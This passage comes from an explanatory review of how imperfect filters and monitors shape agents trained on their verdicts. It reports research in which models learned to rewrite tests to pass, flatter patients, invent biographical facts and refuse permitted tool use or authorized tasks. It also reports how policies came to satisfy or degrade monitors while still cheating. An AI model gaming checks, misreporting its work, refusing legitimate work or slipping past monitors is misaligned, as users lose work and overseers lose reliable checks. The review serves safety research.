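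Readers raised several objections to the filter. One suggested that the judge had missed some cheating, so the data was not clean. The researchers replied that they had read a large share of the 146 examples, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed the two or three cheats they found that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. This answers the objection fairly well, at least for cheating in the code.

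Another reader suspected a selection effect. If the filter removed the problems on which the model was most likely to cheat, the remaining data would show it talking about cheating mainly where it had little chance to cheat. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten attempts per problem. Even if the model cheated on a problem 80% of the time, ten attempts would include at least one honest answer 89% of the time, so most such problems would stay in the data. The reader noted that this answers the objection only if the researchers kept one answer per problem. If they kept every honest answer, problems that invite cheating would still contribute fewer examples.

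A third reader asked to see random examples, in case the published ones were unusually suspicious. The researchers drew ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent, so a modest amount of questionable reasoning was apparently enough to produce the effect. Several readers proposed training on the code alone, without the reasoning, to see if the effect disappears. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

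The experiment shows that even a perfect monitor of final actions doesn't guarantee a clean policy, because the agent is also trained on everything else in the example. It doesn't show that ordinary rejection sampling makes agents worse. The harm came from sampling under a bad instruction and then deleting that instruction, which few developers would do on purpose, and the researchers doubt that this is why leading models cheat.

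### Unsafe behavior left over from the original model

One remedy would be to train the agent on good reasoning as well as good answers. Deliberative alignment does this for safety. A strong reasoning model reads a written policy and a request, reasons about how the policy applies, and replies. Developers then remove the policy from these examples, filter out the bad ones, and train another model on the remaining reasoning and replies.

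Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers of up to 70 billion parameters and six students of up to 14 billion. The method made the students safer. An attacker that revised its prompts over several turns succeeded on 68% of requests with the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 18% after training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%. Larger and safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Training with the smallest teacher badly damaged general ability, and the largest student lost about half of its score.

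The students' failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that drew an unsafe reply drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe replies often contained safety reasoning. Testing each situation only once can therefore miss much of the remaining risk. An agent that handles a temptation properly seven times out of eight has a 74% chance of failing at least once in ten encounters.

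To find out where the unsafe replies came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the chat model it had been before this training. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' word probabilities, averaged over each reply. The divergence tended to be lower for unsafe replies, which means the student behaved more like the original model when it failed. The models' internal activations at the end of the reply separated safe from unsafe replies more clearly than the divergence did, and unsafe replies were again closer to the original model.

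The student wrote eight replies, and a selection method used this similarity to return the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. On three sets of attacks, this cut the success rate by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4%, whereas choosing at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, which often follows this kind of training, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so the extra training had not removed the old behavior. The selection method also lowered scores on two general tests by roughly 5% to 11%.

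This evidence is correlational. Training on safety reasoning changes how a model writes, so any reply that the training barely affected will resemble the original model's, whatever made it unsafe. Still, the similarity measure is useful, since selecting replies with it improved safety without a separate safety classifier. The same selection barely helped models with ordinary instruction training, which suggests that the effect is limited to students that have learned to reason about safety.

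Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar view from different evidence. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, when its safety training covers a situation poorly. If so, fine-tuning on approved actions leaves the old policy in place and improves the agent's conduct more in some situations than in others.

### What reasons add to approved behavior

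Training on approved actions alone mostly makes the agent take the rejected action less often in situations that resemble the training data, and for Yu's agent and Claude Sonnet 4 the reduction was less than a third. This is partly because the training loss is small for any action to which the policy already assigns a high probability. If an agent already declines to steal in most situations, training it on another example of declining changes little.

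The same loss helps explain why the cheating experiment and the one by Kutasov and colleagues had opposite results, although their procedures were nearly the same. Both teams sampled text under an extra instruction, kept the examples with acceptable outcomes and deleted the instruction before training. The instruction used by Kutasov and colleagues encouraged openness and honesty, while the one in the cheating experiment encouraged passing tests by any means. All the kept examples had approved outcomes, so most of the difference probably came from the reasoning, which neither filter judged. Without the instruction, the policy was less likely to produce that reasoning, so training had to change the policy more to make it likely.

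Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement. They placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training and left it there, and misalignment fell further. A policy is less likely to behave well after such an instruction, so it again had more to learn from the answers.

This suggests that developers using a norm filter could include the reasons for a revision in the training target instead of discarding the critique. In the email example, the agent would first write that the client needs only the new date and that Maria spoke to her manager in confidence, and then write the email. Unlike the email's wording, this explanation would also apply to the supplier's question about a colleague's divorce. Nobody has yet tested this with a norm filter on an agent's actions, and Pathmanathan and Huang's results are a reason for caution, since their student models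 learned to reason about safety but sometimes still gave the unsafe reply.

Checking written reasons may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If an agent works this way, the explanation it gives a filter would contain less of what led to the action, and developers would have to rely more on whether the agent still behaves well in situations unlike those it trained on.

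## What the filter's mistakes teach the policy

A filter that checks actions as they happen makes its mistakes one at a time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model reviews risky commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and passes 17% of actions that go beyond what the user authorized, although the second figure comes from only 52 cases. In a test from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the filter blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers who approved commands by hand caught 13.6%.

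At decision time, a false accept lets one bad command run. A false block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

The same verdicts would do more damage if developers used them to select training data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. If several such runs entered a training set, the policy could learn to treat vague requests from any user as permission.

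### Violations that the filter lets in

The number of violations in the training data depends on the policy as well as the filter. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of false accepts among the accepted samples as

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

where α is the share of the policy's samples that are good and ε is the share of bad samples that the filter passes. The formula assumes that the filter never blocks a good sample.

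Suppose ε is 17%, as in Claude Code. If 95% of the policy's proposals in some situation are acceptable, violations make up 0.9% of the kept examples. If half are acceptable, the figure is 15%, and if only 5% are, it is 76%. The share of violations in the training data is therefore highest in the situations where the policy proposes them most often. Sampling more attempts keeps these situations in the training set, but it also adds their false accepts.

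Even a tiny share of false accepts can have large effects later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must reach a target by combining a few numbers, using each once. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test that checks it, and it returns both. It can write a correct expression, or it can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers could compare every answer with the original puzzle, so they knew exactly how often a model cheated.

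1. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions. It occasionally cheated when it could not find an honest answer.
2. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats.
3. They fine-tuned smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the kept solutions.
4. They trained these models further with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding answers that passed the same kind of test.

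The models almost never cheated immediately after fine-tuning, but cheating rose sharply within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating 96.3% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, and 85.0% of the time when it sampled words with some randomness. Qwen3-8B also came to cheat habitually.

Neither of these models learned to cheat when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning. When they removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy tested. This comparison is strong evidence that the few false accepts caused the later cheating.

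The leaked examples apparently also determined the method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

A model that imitated the training data perfectly would cheat about 1.2% of the time. A developer who tested these models only after fine-tuning would have found almost nothing wrong, but later training could reward the cheating that remains. This is a strong reason to repeat the tests for internalization after further training, preferably training that rewards the bad behavior.

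Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after both stages, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether small models cheated little because their training data contained too few cheats. They built training sets of 2,000 examples with different shares of cheats and again followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Final cheating rate with 5% cheats | Final cheating rate with 10% or 20% cheats |
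|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

A larger share of cheats made cheating start sooner in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B did not start cheating after fine-tuning on a set with nearly 200 cheats among 15,599 examples, but it did after fine-tuning on one with 100 among 2,000, so the share seems to matter more than the number. The Qwen2.5-3B result is harder to interpret. That model cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may have reduced its cheating.

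The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Before training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems. After both stages of training, it cheated in 38%. The cheats there took new forms, such as code that returned the answers the visible tests expected, so the model had evidently learned something more general than how to overwrite one file.

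The filter here was a software test, and no social norm was involved. The cheats were blatant, and the later training rewarded exactly what the filter had missed. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a norm model.

### Acceptable actions that the filter stops

Suppose the filter in the email example flags every message that mentions a colleague's health. Maria asks the agent to tell her insurer about her treatment, and the filter blocks the email. When the filter runs at decision time, the block appears in a log, and Maria notices and sends the email herself. If developers train the agent on the filter's verdicts, it stops proposing such emails. The log then no longer shows these blocks, so the mistake is harder to find.

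The training method determines what the agent does instead. With rejection sampling, the filter removes emails about health from the data, and the agent falls back on whatever else it would have written. With critique-and-revise, the rewrite may be a refusal, which then becomes the training target.

Small agents can pick up refusals very easily. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to use software tools, partly on public data. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals in which an assistant said it lacked the right tools. About 16% of all training examples began without a tool call.

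On a public test of tool use, the trained model's accuracy in one main category fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The original model called a tool on all 400 of the simplest requests, whereas the trained one answered 374 of them without a call. In 255 of these answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. The researchers' own tests, which resembled the training tasks, did not reveal this problem.

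Removing the refusals restored accuracy to 84.8%, but it also removed the examples that had taught the model when to decline. Of 240 requests that none of the offered tools could fulfill, the model now declined 180, compared with 213 before any training. Adding examples in which a tool looked relevant but could not fulfill the request raised the number to 215. However, in an online shop that the model had never seen, those examples also increased the number of irreversible steps, such as purchases and refunds, that it took without asking the user, from 24 to 64.

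These refusals came from public datasets rather than from a norm filter's false blocks, but a filter that replaces blocked actions with refusals would produce similar examples. Correct refusals can also spread to other tasks. When Kovalenko and Redchych added tasks that actually lacked the necessary tool, another small model, Falcon3-3B, dropped from 6.2 tool calls per shopping task to 0.01.

The wording of refusals in the training data affects how often a model answers harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that only state a refusal with examples that only explain what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of a set of these harmless prompts after training with 256 bare refusals, and 16% after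 training with 2,048. Models trained with 256 to 1,024 explanations alone answered 71% to 75%, and still complied with very few harmful prompts. Developers who have to include blocked cases could therefore keep the filter's reason and leave out the stock refusal, although these results come from chat prompts.

Leading agents already show the same kind of overcaution. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built matched tasks with the same tools and workflow. One version looks risky but the user has authorized it, and another looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

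| Agent | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed (%) | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with a filter on its tool calls | 18.2 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with corrected reasoning | 57.8 | 99.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |

The two Qwen rows suggest that most of the uncompleted tasks were within the model's ability, since the uncensored version finished 90% of them. The filter in the second row blocked more legitimate work and added almost no safety, because GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. If developers gave the agent one attempt at each task and trained it only on the completed runs, the data would be missing more than four fifths of the authorized tasks that look risky.

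In the third row, a separate model revises the agent's reasoning just before it acts. Yang and colleagues trained this model on corrections of both unsafe actions and needless refusals, and it doubled the completion rate without reducing safety on the forbidden tasks. But across all tasks, including openly harmful ones, GPT-5.5's safety fell by 3.9 points. Developers could try the same balance of corrections in a fine-tuning set, but they would first need someone to find the actions that the filter wrongly blocked.

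One false block may also produce several bad examples. In an experiment from *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused none of a set of ordinary agent tasks, but refused 14.8% of them when its context already contained 20 refusals. The refusal rate of the larger Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, while the rates of the Qwen and Gemma models changed much less. If an early block makes a susceptible agent refuse, its later steps in the same run may also be overcautious, and a filter that checks only for harm would approve them all.

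### Norms on which people disagree

Many verdicts about conduct leave more room for disagreement than one about cheating in an arithmetic puzzle. Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the moral labels in the Jiminy Cricket games by showing each of 210 randomly chosen labeled moments, with the 15 preceding turns of play, to five crowdworkers. The workers saw a moral issue in 81% of the situations and agreed with the label of good or bad 67% of the time. Agreement fell to 50% when the label also had to match on who was affected, the player or someone else, and to 24% when it had to match on severity too.

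The workers also disagreed with one another. Any two gave overlapping good-or-bad ratings 83% of the time, but much of that overlap would happen by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.30.

Some of this disagreement comes from context rather than values. The labels mark breaking into a house as wrong regardless of what happened earlier, while the workers had read the preceding turns. The workers were also not representative of people in general, since 70% were white and 66% described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data all lean heavily toward Western norms.

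The workers judged the labels used to score an agent's conduct, not Delphi's verdicts, so the study does not measure the accuracy of GALAD's norm model. It does change how to read the earlier results, because the oracle filter that nearly eliminated immoral acts is perfect only according to those labels, which readers of the same scenes accept about two thirds of the time.

Current language models are much better at predicting what most people think is appropriate, at least in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any participant did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96% of them. The comparison somewhat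 favors the models, because they were asked to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions.

The remaining errors are a problem for training because they are consistent. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, probably with hymns and prayers in mind, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. A second model reviewing the filter's verdicts would therefore miss more of the filter's mistakes than an independent reviewer would, and the policy would learn the mistakes that both models make.

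Accuracy is much lower for differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents had rated 15 kinds of behavior, each in ten situations. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would find a given act more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking. Asking in the local language helped a little.

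Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. The answers did not match Americans' survey responses especially well. For one model, the surveyed norms of 23 other societies were closer than those of the United States.

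A norm model that receives only a scene and an action would probably apply this default everywhere. Fine-tuning would then make it the agent's default too, even for users in societies with different norms. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning would not correct it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes models trained repeatedly on filtered synthetic data. They improve at first because the filter removes noise, but eventually converge on what the filter encodes, including its biases.

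While the filter is separate, people can inspect its verdicts and change them. Claude Code's filter follows written rules, and a company can edit the lists of what to block, what to allow and which systems to trust. When the testing firm Apollo Research found attacks that got past it, Anthropic mainly gave the filter more information about the agent's surroundings, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The policy has no such list to edit, so if developers find that an agent has learned the wrong norm for some country from fine-tuning, they have to trace the examples responsible, relabel them and train again, or add a new instruction and hope it outweighs what the agent has learned.

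## How hard training pushes on the filter

The harm from a false accept also depends on how strongly training favors it. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favors whatever satisfies the filter, including actions it accepts by mistake. Discarding flagged samples once applies little pressure. The pressure rises when the agent also earns reward for its task, because some violations the filter misses may earn more than any action the norms allow.

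### Picking the best of the approved actions

In the earlier worked example, 20% of the agent's proposals broke a norm, and so did 5% of the actions that passed the filter. If developers draw training examples at random from the approved actions, the share of violations stays at 5% however many they draw. Suppose they instead compare eight approved actions in each situation and train on the one with the highest task reward. In the worst case, a violation always scores higher than an acceptable action, so they pick a violation whenever the eight include one. The chance that they pick a violation is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With no filter, it would be 1 − 0.80⁸, or 83%.

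The filter still makes a large difference, but 34% is more than the 20% the agent started with. Filtering and then selecting for task reward can leave an agent worse behaved than it was before fine-tuning.

| Actions compared (n) | Violations among choices, with filter (%) | Violations among choices, no filter (%) | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 | 0.19 |
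| 4 | 19 | 59 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 34 | 83 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 56 | 97 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 96 | over 99.9 | 3.17 |

The last column gives the value of ln n − (n−1)/n. Picking the best of n samples can move the agent at most this far, in KL divergence, from the policy that supplied them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only a bound, though researchers had commonly treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the model always give the better output, which moves it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

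The bound is nearly exact when every possible output is improbable and n is small, as when an agent writes whole emails. It can be loose when an agent picks from a short list. If the task reward in the worked example depends only on whether an action is a violation, the actual KL divergence at n = 8 is just 0.40 nats, yet violations are almost seven times as common as before. A limit on KL divergence is therefore weak protection against a rare kind of violation.

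These distances are measured from the filtered policy. The filter had already moved the agent by 0.22 nats, so the total distance from the original policy is at most 1.43 nats at n = 8.

If developers repeat the procedure and again pick the best of eight by task reward, the two rounds together amount to picking the best of 64, and violations reach 96%. A second round changes nothing if they select by the filter alone and its verdicts are fixed. Additional samples also bring smaller and smaller gains on the task. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample from the old policy at most n/(n+1) of the time. Going from eight samples to sixteen raises that limit from 89% to 94%, while violations in the example rise from 34% to 56%.

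All of this assumes the worst case. If violations score the same on the task as acceptable actions, their share stays at 5% for any n, and if they score worse, it falls. Developers can check this before training by having people label a sample of approved actions as violations or acceptable, then comparing the task rewards of the two groups.

Reinforcement learning repeats this sort of selection over hundreds of steps, which is how a model could end up cheating 96% of the time after 1.2% of the examples in the *Countdown-Code* training data were cheats.

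### Screening, fixed penalties and graded penalties

Developers who use reinforcement learning can apply a filter's verdicts in three main ways. Screening drops flagged samples from training, so they earn neither reward nor punishment. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from every flagged sample. A graded penalty subtracts more the higher the filter's score, even for samples that would have passed. The pressure on the filter increases in that order because each method gives the policy more information than the last about what triggers the filter.

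An example with four attempts at a programming problem shows the difference. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. The filter scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like cheating, and flags those above 0.5. GRPO, a common training method, makes attempts that beat the group's average reward more probable and the others less probable. The table gives each attempt's reward minus that average under two alternative penalties, either 3 for a flagged attempt or 3 times the filter's score. GRPO then rescales these differences within each group, which does not change their order.

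| Attempt | No filter | Screening | Fixed penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, score 0.1 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 | +2.25 |
| Successful cheat, score 0.9 | +1.5 | dropped | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| Honest failure, score 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Honest failure, score 0.3 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 | −1.35 |

Without a filter, training reinforces the cheat as much as the correct solution. Screening removes the cheat's influence on training, and a fixed penalty discourages the cheat. The graded penalty treats the two honest failures differently only because their scores differ. Training then pushes the policy toward lower scores everywhere, including where the scores are wrong.

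The rewards in this example come from an experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could cheat by replacing the function that tests its code. A monitor, a filter that judges samples during training, checked samples for this kind of cheating.

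A preliminary version of the experiment from December 2025 had three training runs per method. After training without a monitor, the model cheated on 79% of new problems. With a monitor that was always right, screening looked almost as effective as a penalty (0.9% versus about 0%).

Screening did worse in the November 2026 paper. Each method had ten runs, each twice as long, and cheating took over in four of the ten screened runs even though a perfect monitor removed every cheat from the data. This could happen because a response counted as cheating only if it successfully replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data, as did failed attempts to cheat. The model learned from these to replace the tests, and nothing discouraged it.

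A norm filter can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose it flags emails that disclose a colleague's illness but does not flag the agent's habit of searching medical records before it writes. Screening keeps every run in which the agent reads the records and then sends a discreet email, so training on them can strengthen the habit until some disclosure gets past the filter. A wider definition of the violation would help, and so would a stricter cutoff that catches doubtful cases.

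### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. They compared these with two realistic monitors, applied as penalties. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge. On a test set collected beforehand, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. During training, the artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat both at preventing cheating and preserving the model's skill.

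The comparison with the probe is not quite fair, because the probe caught only 51% of the cheats in the test set, while a 70% artificial monitor catches 70% by construction. The judge is a better comparison because it caught 67%. Its false alarm rate was 3.5%, against the artificial monitor's 30%, yet it did no better. This is because the judge's errors followed patterns that the agent could learn in training, while the artificial monitor's errors were random.

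Theory predicts the same difference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checks. When errors are random, they slow learning by the factor

J = 1 − (false accept rate) − (false block rate)

where the false accept rate is the share of bad samples that pass and the false block rate is the share of good samples that fail. The filter in the worked example has rates of 20% and 5%, so J is 0.75 and the policy would learn at about three quarters of the normal speed. At J = 0, the verdicts carry no information, and below zero they teach the opposite of what developers want.

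In one surveyed experiment, a model improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on a random 40% of its training questions. It reached 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Other studies found lasting losses when training time was limited.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Consistent false blocks triggered by an answer's format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. Consistent false accepts did much more harm.

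| What the checker did | Correct answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Judged every answer correctly | 85.6 |
| Also passed any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 |
| Also passed any answer containing "python" | 0.6 |

Arbitrary words triggered both planted flaws, but the effects differed. With "Certainly", the model still reasoned mostly correctly, and learning stalled once nearly every answer earned a reward. With "python", it switched to writing imitation program code with made-up results. The outcome depended on how often the model already did what triggered the error, and on how much higher those answers scored than its others. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and a flaw that rarely mattered at first could end in collapse. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

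This is a problem for norm models because their errors are systematic. A filter's average accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained an agent on long tasks with an imperfect check.

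### Suppressing cheating without spoiling the monitor

Policies can learn to satisfy a monitor while still breaking the rule it is meant to enforce. A stronger penalty discourages rule-breaking, but it also increases the incentive to satisfy the monitor by any means.

Wong and colleagues calculate when honesty earns more reward than cheating. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a successful cheat earns 3.5 and incurs the penalty nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, gains 3 on the 35% of problems the model can solve, and loses 3 to a false alarm one time in ten, for an average of 1.25. By the same arithmetic, honesty earns more with these rewards and this penalty when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model can solve.

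At a solve rate of 35%, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate. This threshold rises to 90% at a solve rate of 20% and falls to about 75% at 49%. Easier problems should therefore make a mediocre monitor more effective, and in the experiments, models did cheat less often when the training set contained easier problems. This held even without a monitor, when cheating is always rewarded. In those runs, cheating took over 60% of the time on the easiest set and 100% on the hardest. The model probably gets so much reward from honest work on easy problems that it has less to gain from cheating.

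To compare the monitors' influence, the researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before cheating appeared. Runs with more influential monitors had less cheating (correlation −0.65). They also tended to damage the probe more, though this correlation was weaker (0.24). A damaged probe gave the same text lower scores when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's.

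Cheating still took over when intervention was very weak, either because the penalty was half the reward for a correct solution or because the monitor flagged few samples. When intervention was very strong, with a graded penalty of up to twice that reward, 40% of the runs instead ended with a model that avoided penalties by returning only wrong answers.

Screening did not damage the probe, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. For the language model judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty. The judge lost 43% of its accuracy over three of the penalty runs, and three other judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same model's outputs. A new judge brought in after training is therefore only a partial check on what the policy has learned.

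A probe can also deteriorate when the model doesn't cheat. In one run, the researchers made the probe so sensitive that it penalized about 60% of the early samples, all of them honest. The model never started cheating, but by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the falling number of flags would have thought the training had succeeded, without knowing whether the probe could still recognize a violation.

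The team then applied its lessons to two other tasks, again with ten runs per method. In a medical chat, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and learned to flatter. When writing biographies, it earned extra credit for detail, and learned to invent facts. Both failures are forms of dishonesty, so they are closer to violations of social norms than test tampering is.

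The improved setups used monitors that flagged more readily, and they trained the model on easier problems. The judge version used a stronger judge, and the probe version used screening instead of a penalty. In the medical chat, both cut flattery by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. In the biographies, the improved judge cut invention by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

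A stronger judge, GLM 5.1, also helped with the programming problems. It had scored about the same as the original judge on the test set, but the model trained under it solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% under the original judge. All of these results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first. The researchers also knew exactly which loophole to look for, whereas developers of a norm filter seldom know in advance which of its mistakes will matter.

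### Outputs that gather near the cutoff

Training pressure can also make a filter less useful without changing its accuracy on any given action. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) considers a chat model whose replies pass through a safety filter before users see them. Developers often train such a model to trigger the filter less. Ball and Haupt argue that this tends to produce replies just below the filter's cutoff, where its classifications are least certain and it produces the most false positives and false negatives.

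Their argument rests on a simple calculation. Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that a reply is unsafe, and suppose the filter blocks replies with t ≥ 0.5. A reply that gets through is worth u − t, where u is its usefulness and t is the expected harm. A blocked reply is worth −(1 − t)λ, where λ is the loss to the user when a safe reply is blocked. If u = 1 and λ = 1, the value falls from 1 at t = 0 to about 0.5 just below the cutoff. It then drops to −0.5 at the cutoff and climbs back to 0 at t = 1. The worst replies for the system as a whole are therefore those right at the cutoff, where the filter is least certain.

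Their remedy, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for replies that are easy to classify:

R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5, and R = u − t if t < 0.5

A separate model of human preferences supplies u. The researchers trained four models with this reward, then again with only the filter's estimate. GPT-4.1 graded the results from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harm, with the filter on throughout.

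| Model | Helpfulness: before / full reward / filter only | Harm: before / full reward / filter only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 2.26 / 1.40 | 0.27 / 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 2.75 / 2.75 | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 2.66 / 2.67 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 2.71 / 2.80 | 0.14 / 0.03 / 0.05 |

Harm fell for every model, and helpfulness hardly changed for the three larger ones. The smallest model's helpfulness rose slightly with the full reward but fell from 2.13 to 1.40 when it was trained on the filter alone. It had learned to refuse almost everything, which is an easy way to produce replies that the filter classifies with high confidence. A small agent trained only to satisfy a norm filter could similarly learn to do nothing.

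The experiment gives better evidence for Ball and Haupt's method than for the problem it is meant to fix. They did not measure whether ordinary training gathers replies near the cutoff, and they did not compare their method with simply training a model to trigger the filter less. Whether replies gather there should also depend on how developers use the filter's verdicts. Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no filter does not favor borderline actions. Adding task reward does favor them if riskier actions earn more reward, because the approved action with the highest reward will then often be one that only just passed.

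Boundary Guidance is also a poor fit for an agent that may have to run without its filter. When λ is 1, the calculation scores a blocked reply at t − 1, but the reward leaves out the −1, so a plainly unsafe reply can earn almost a full point more than an equally useful safe one. That may be acceptable when the filter is certain to catch the unsafe reply.

The team saw a hint of the danger in another experiment, where they rewarded models for making their replies to harmful prompts more obviously unsafe so that the filter would catch them more easily. The number of blocked replies from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 33 to 305, but the harm that got through also rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all of them. Developers who want models to keep following norms without the filter would do better to reward only actions on the safe side of the cutoff. They could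 also train with a stricter cutoff than the one they use in deployment, to leave a margin for borderline actions.

### Imitating an imperfect teacher too closely

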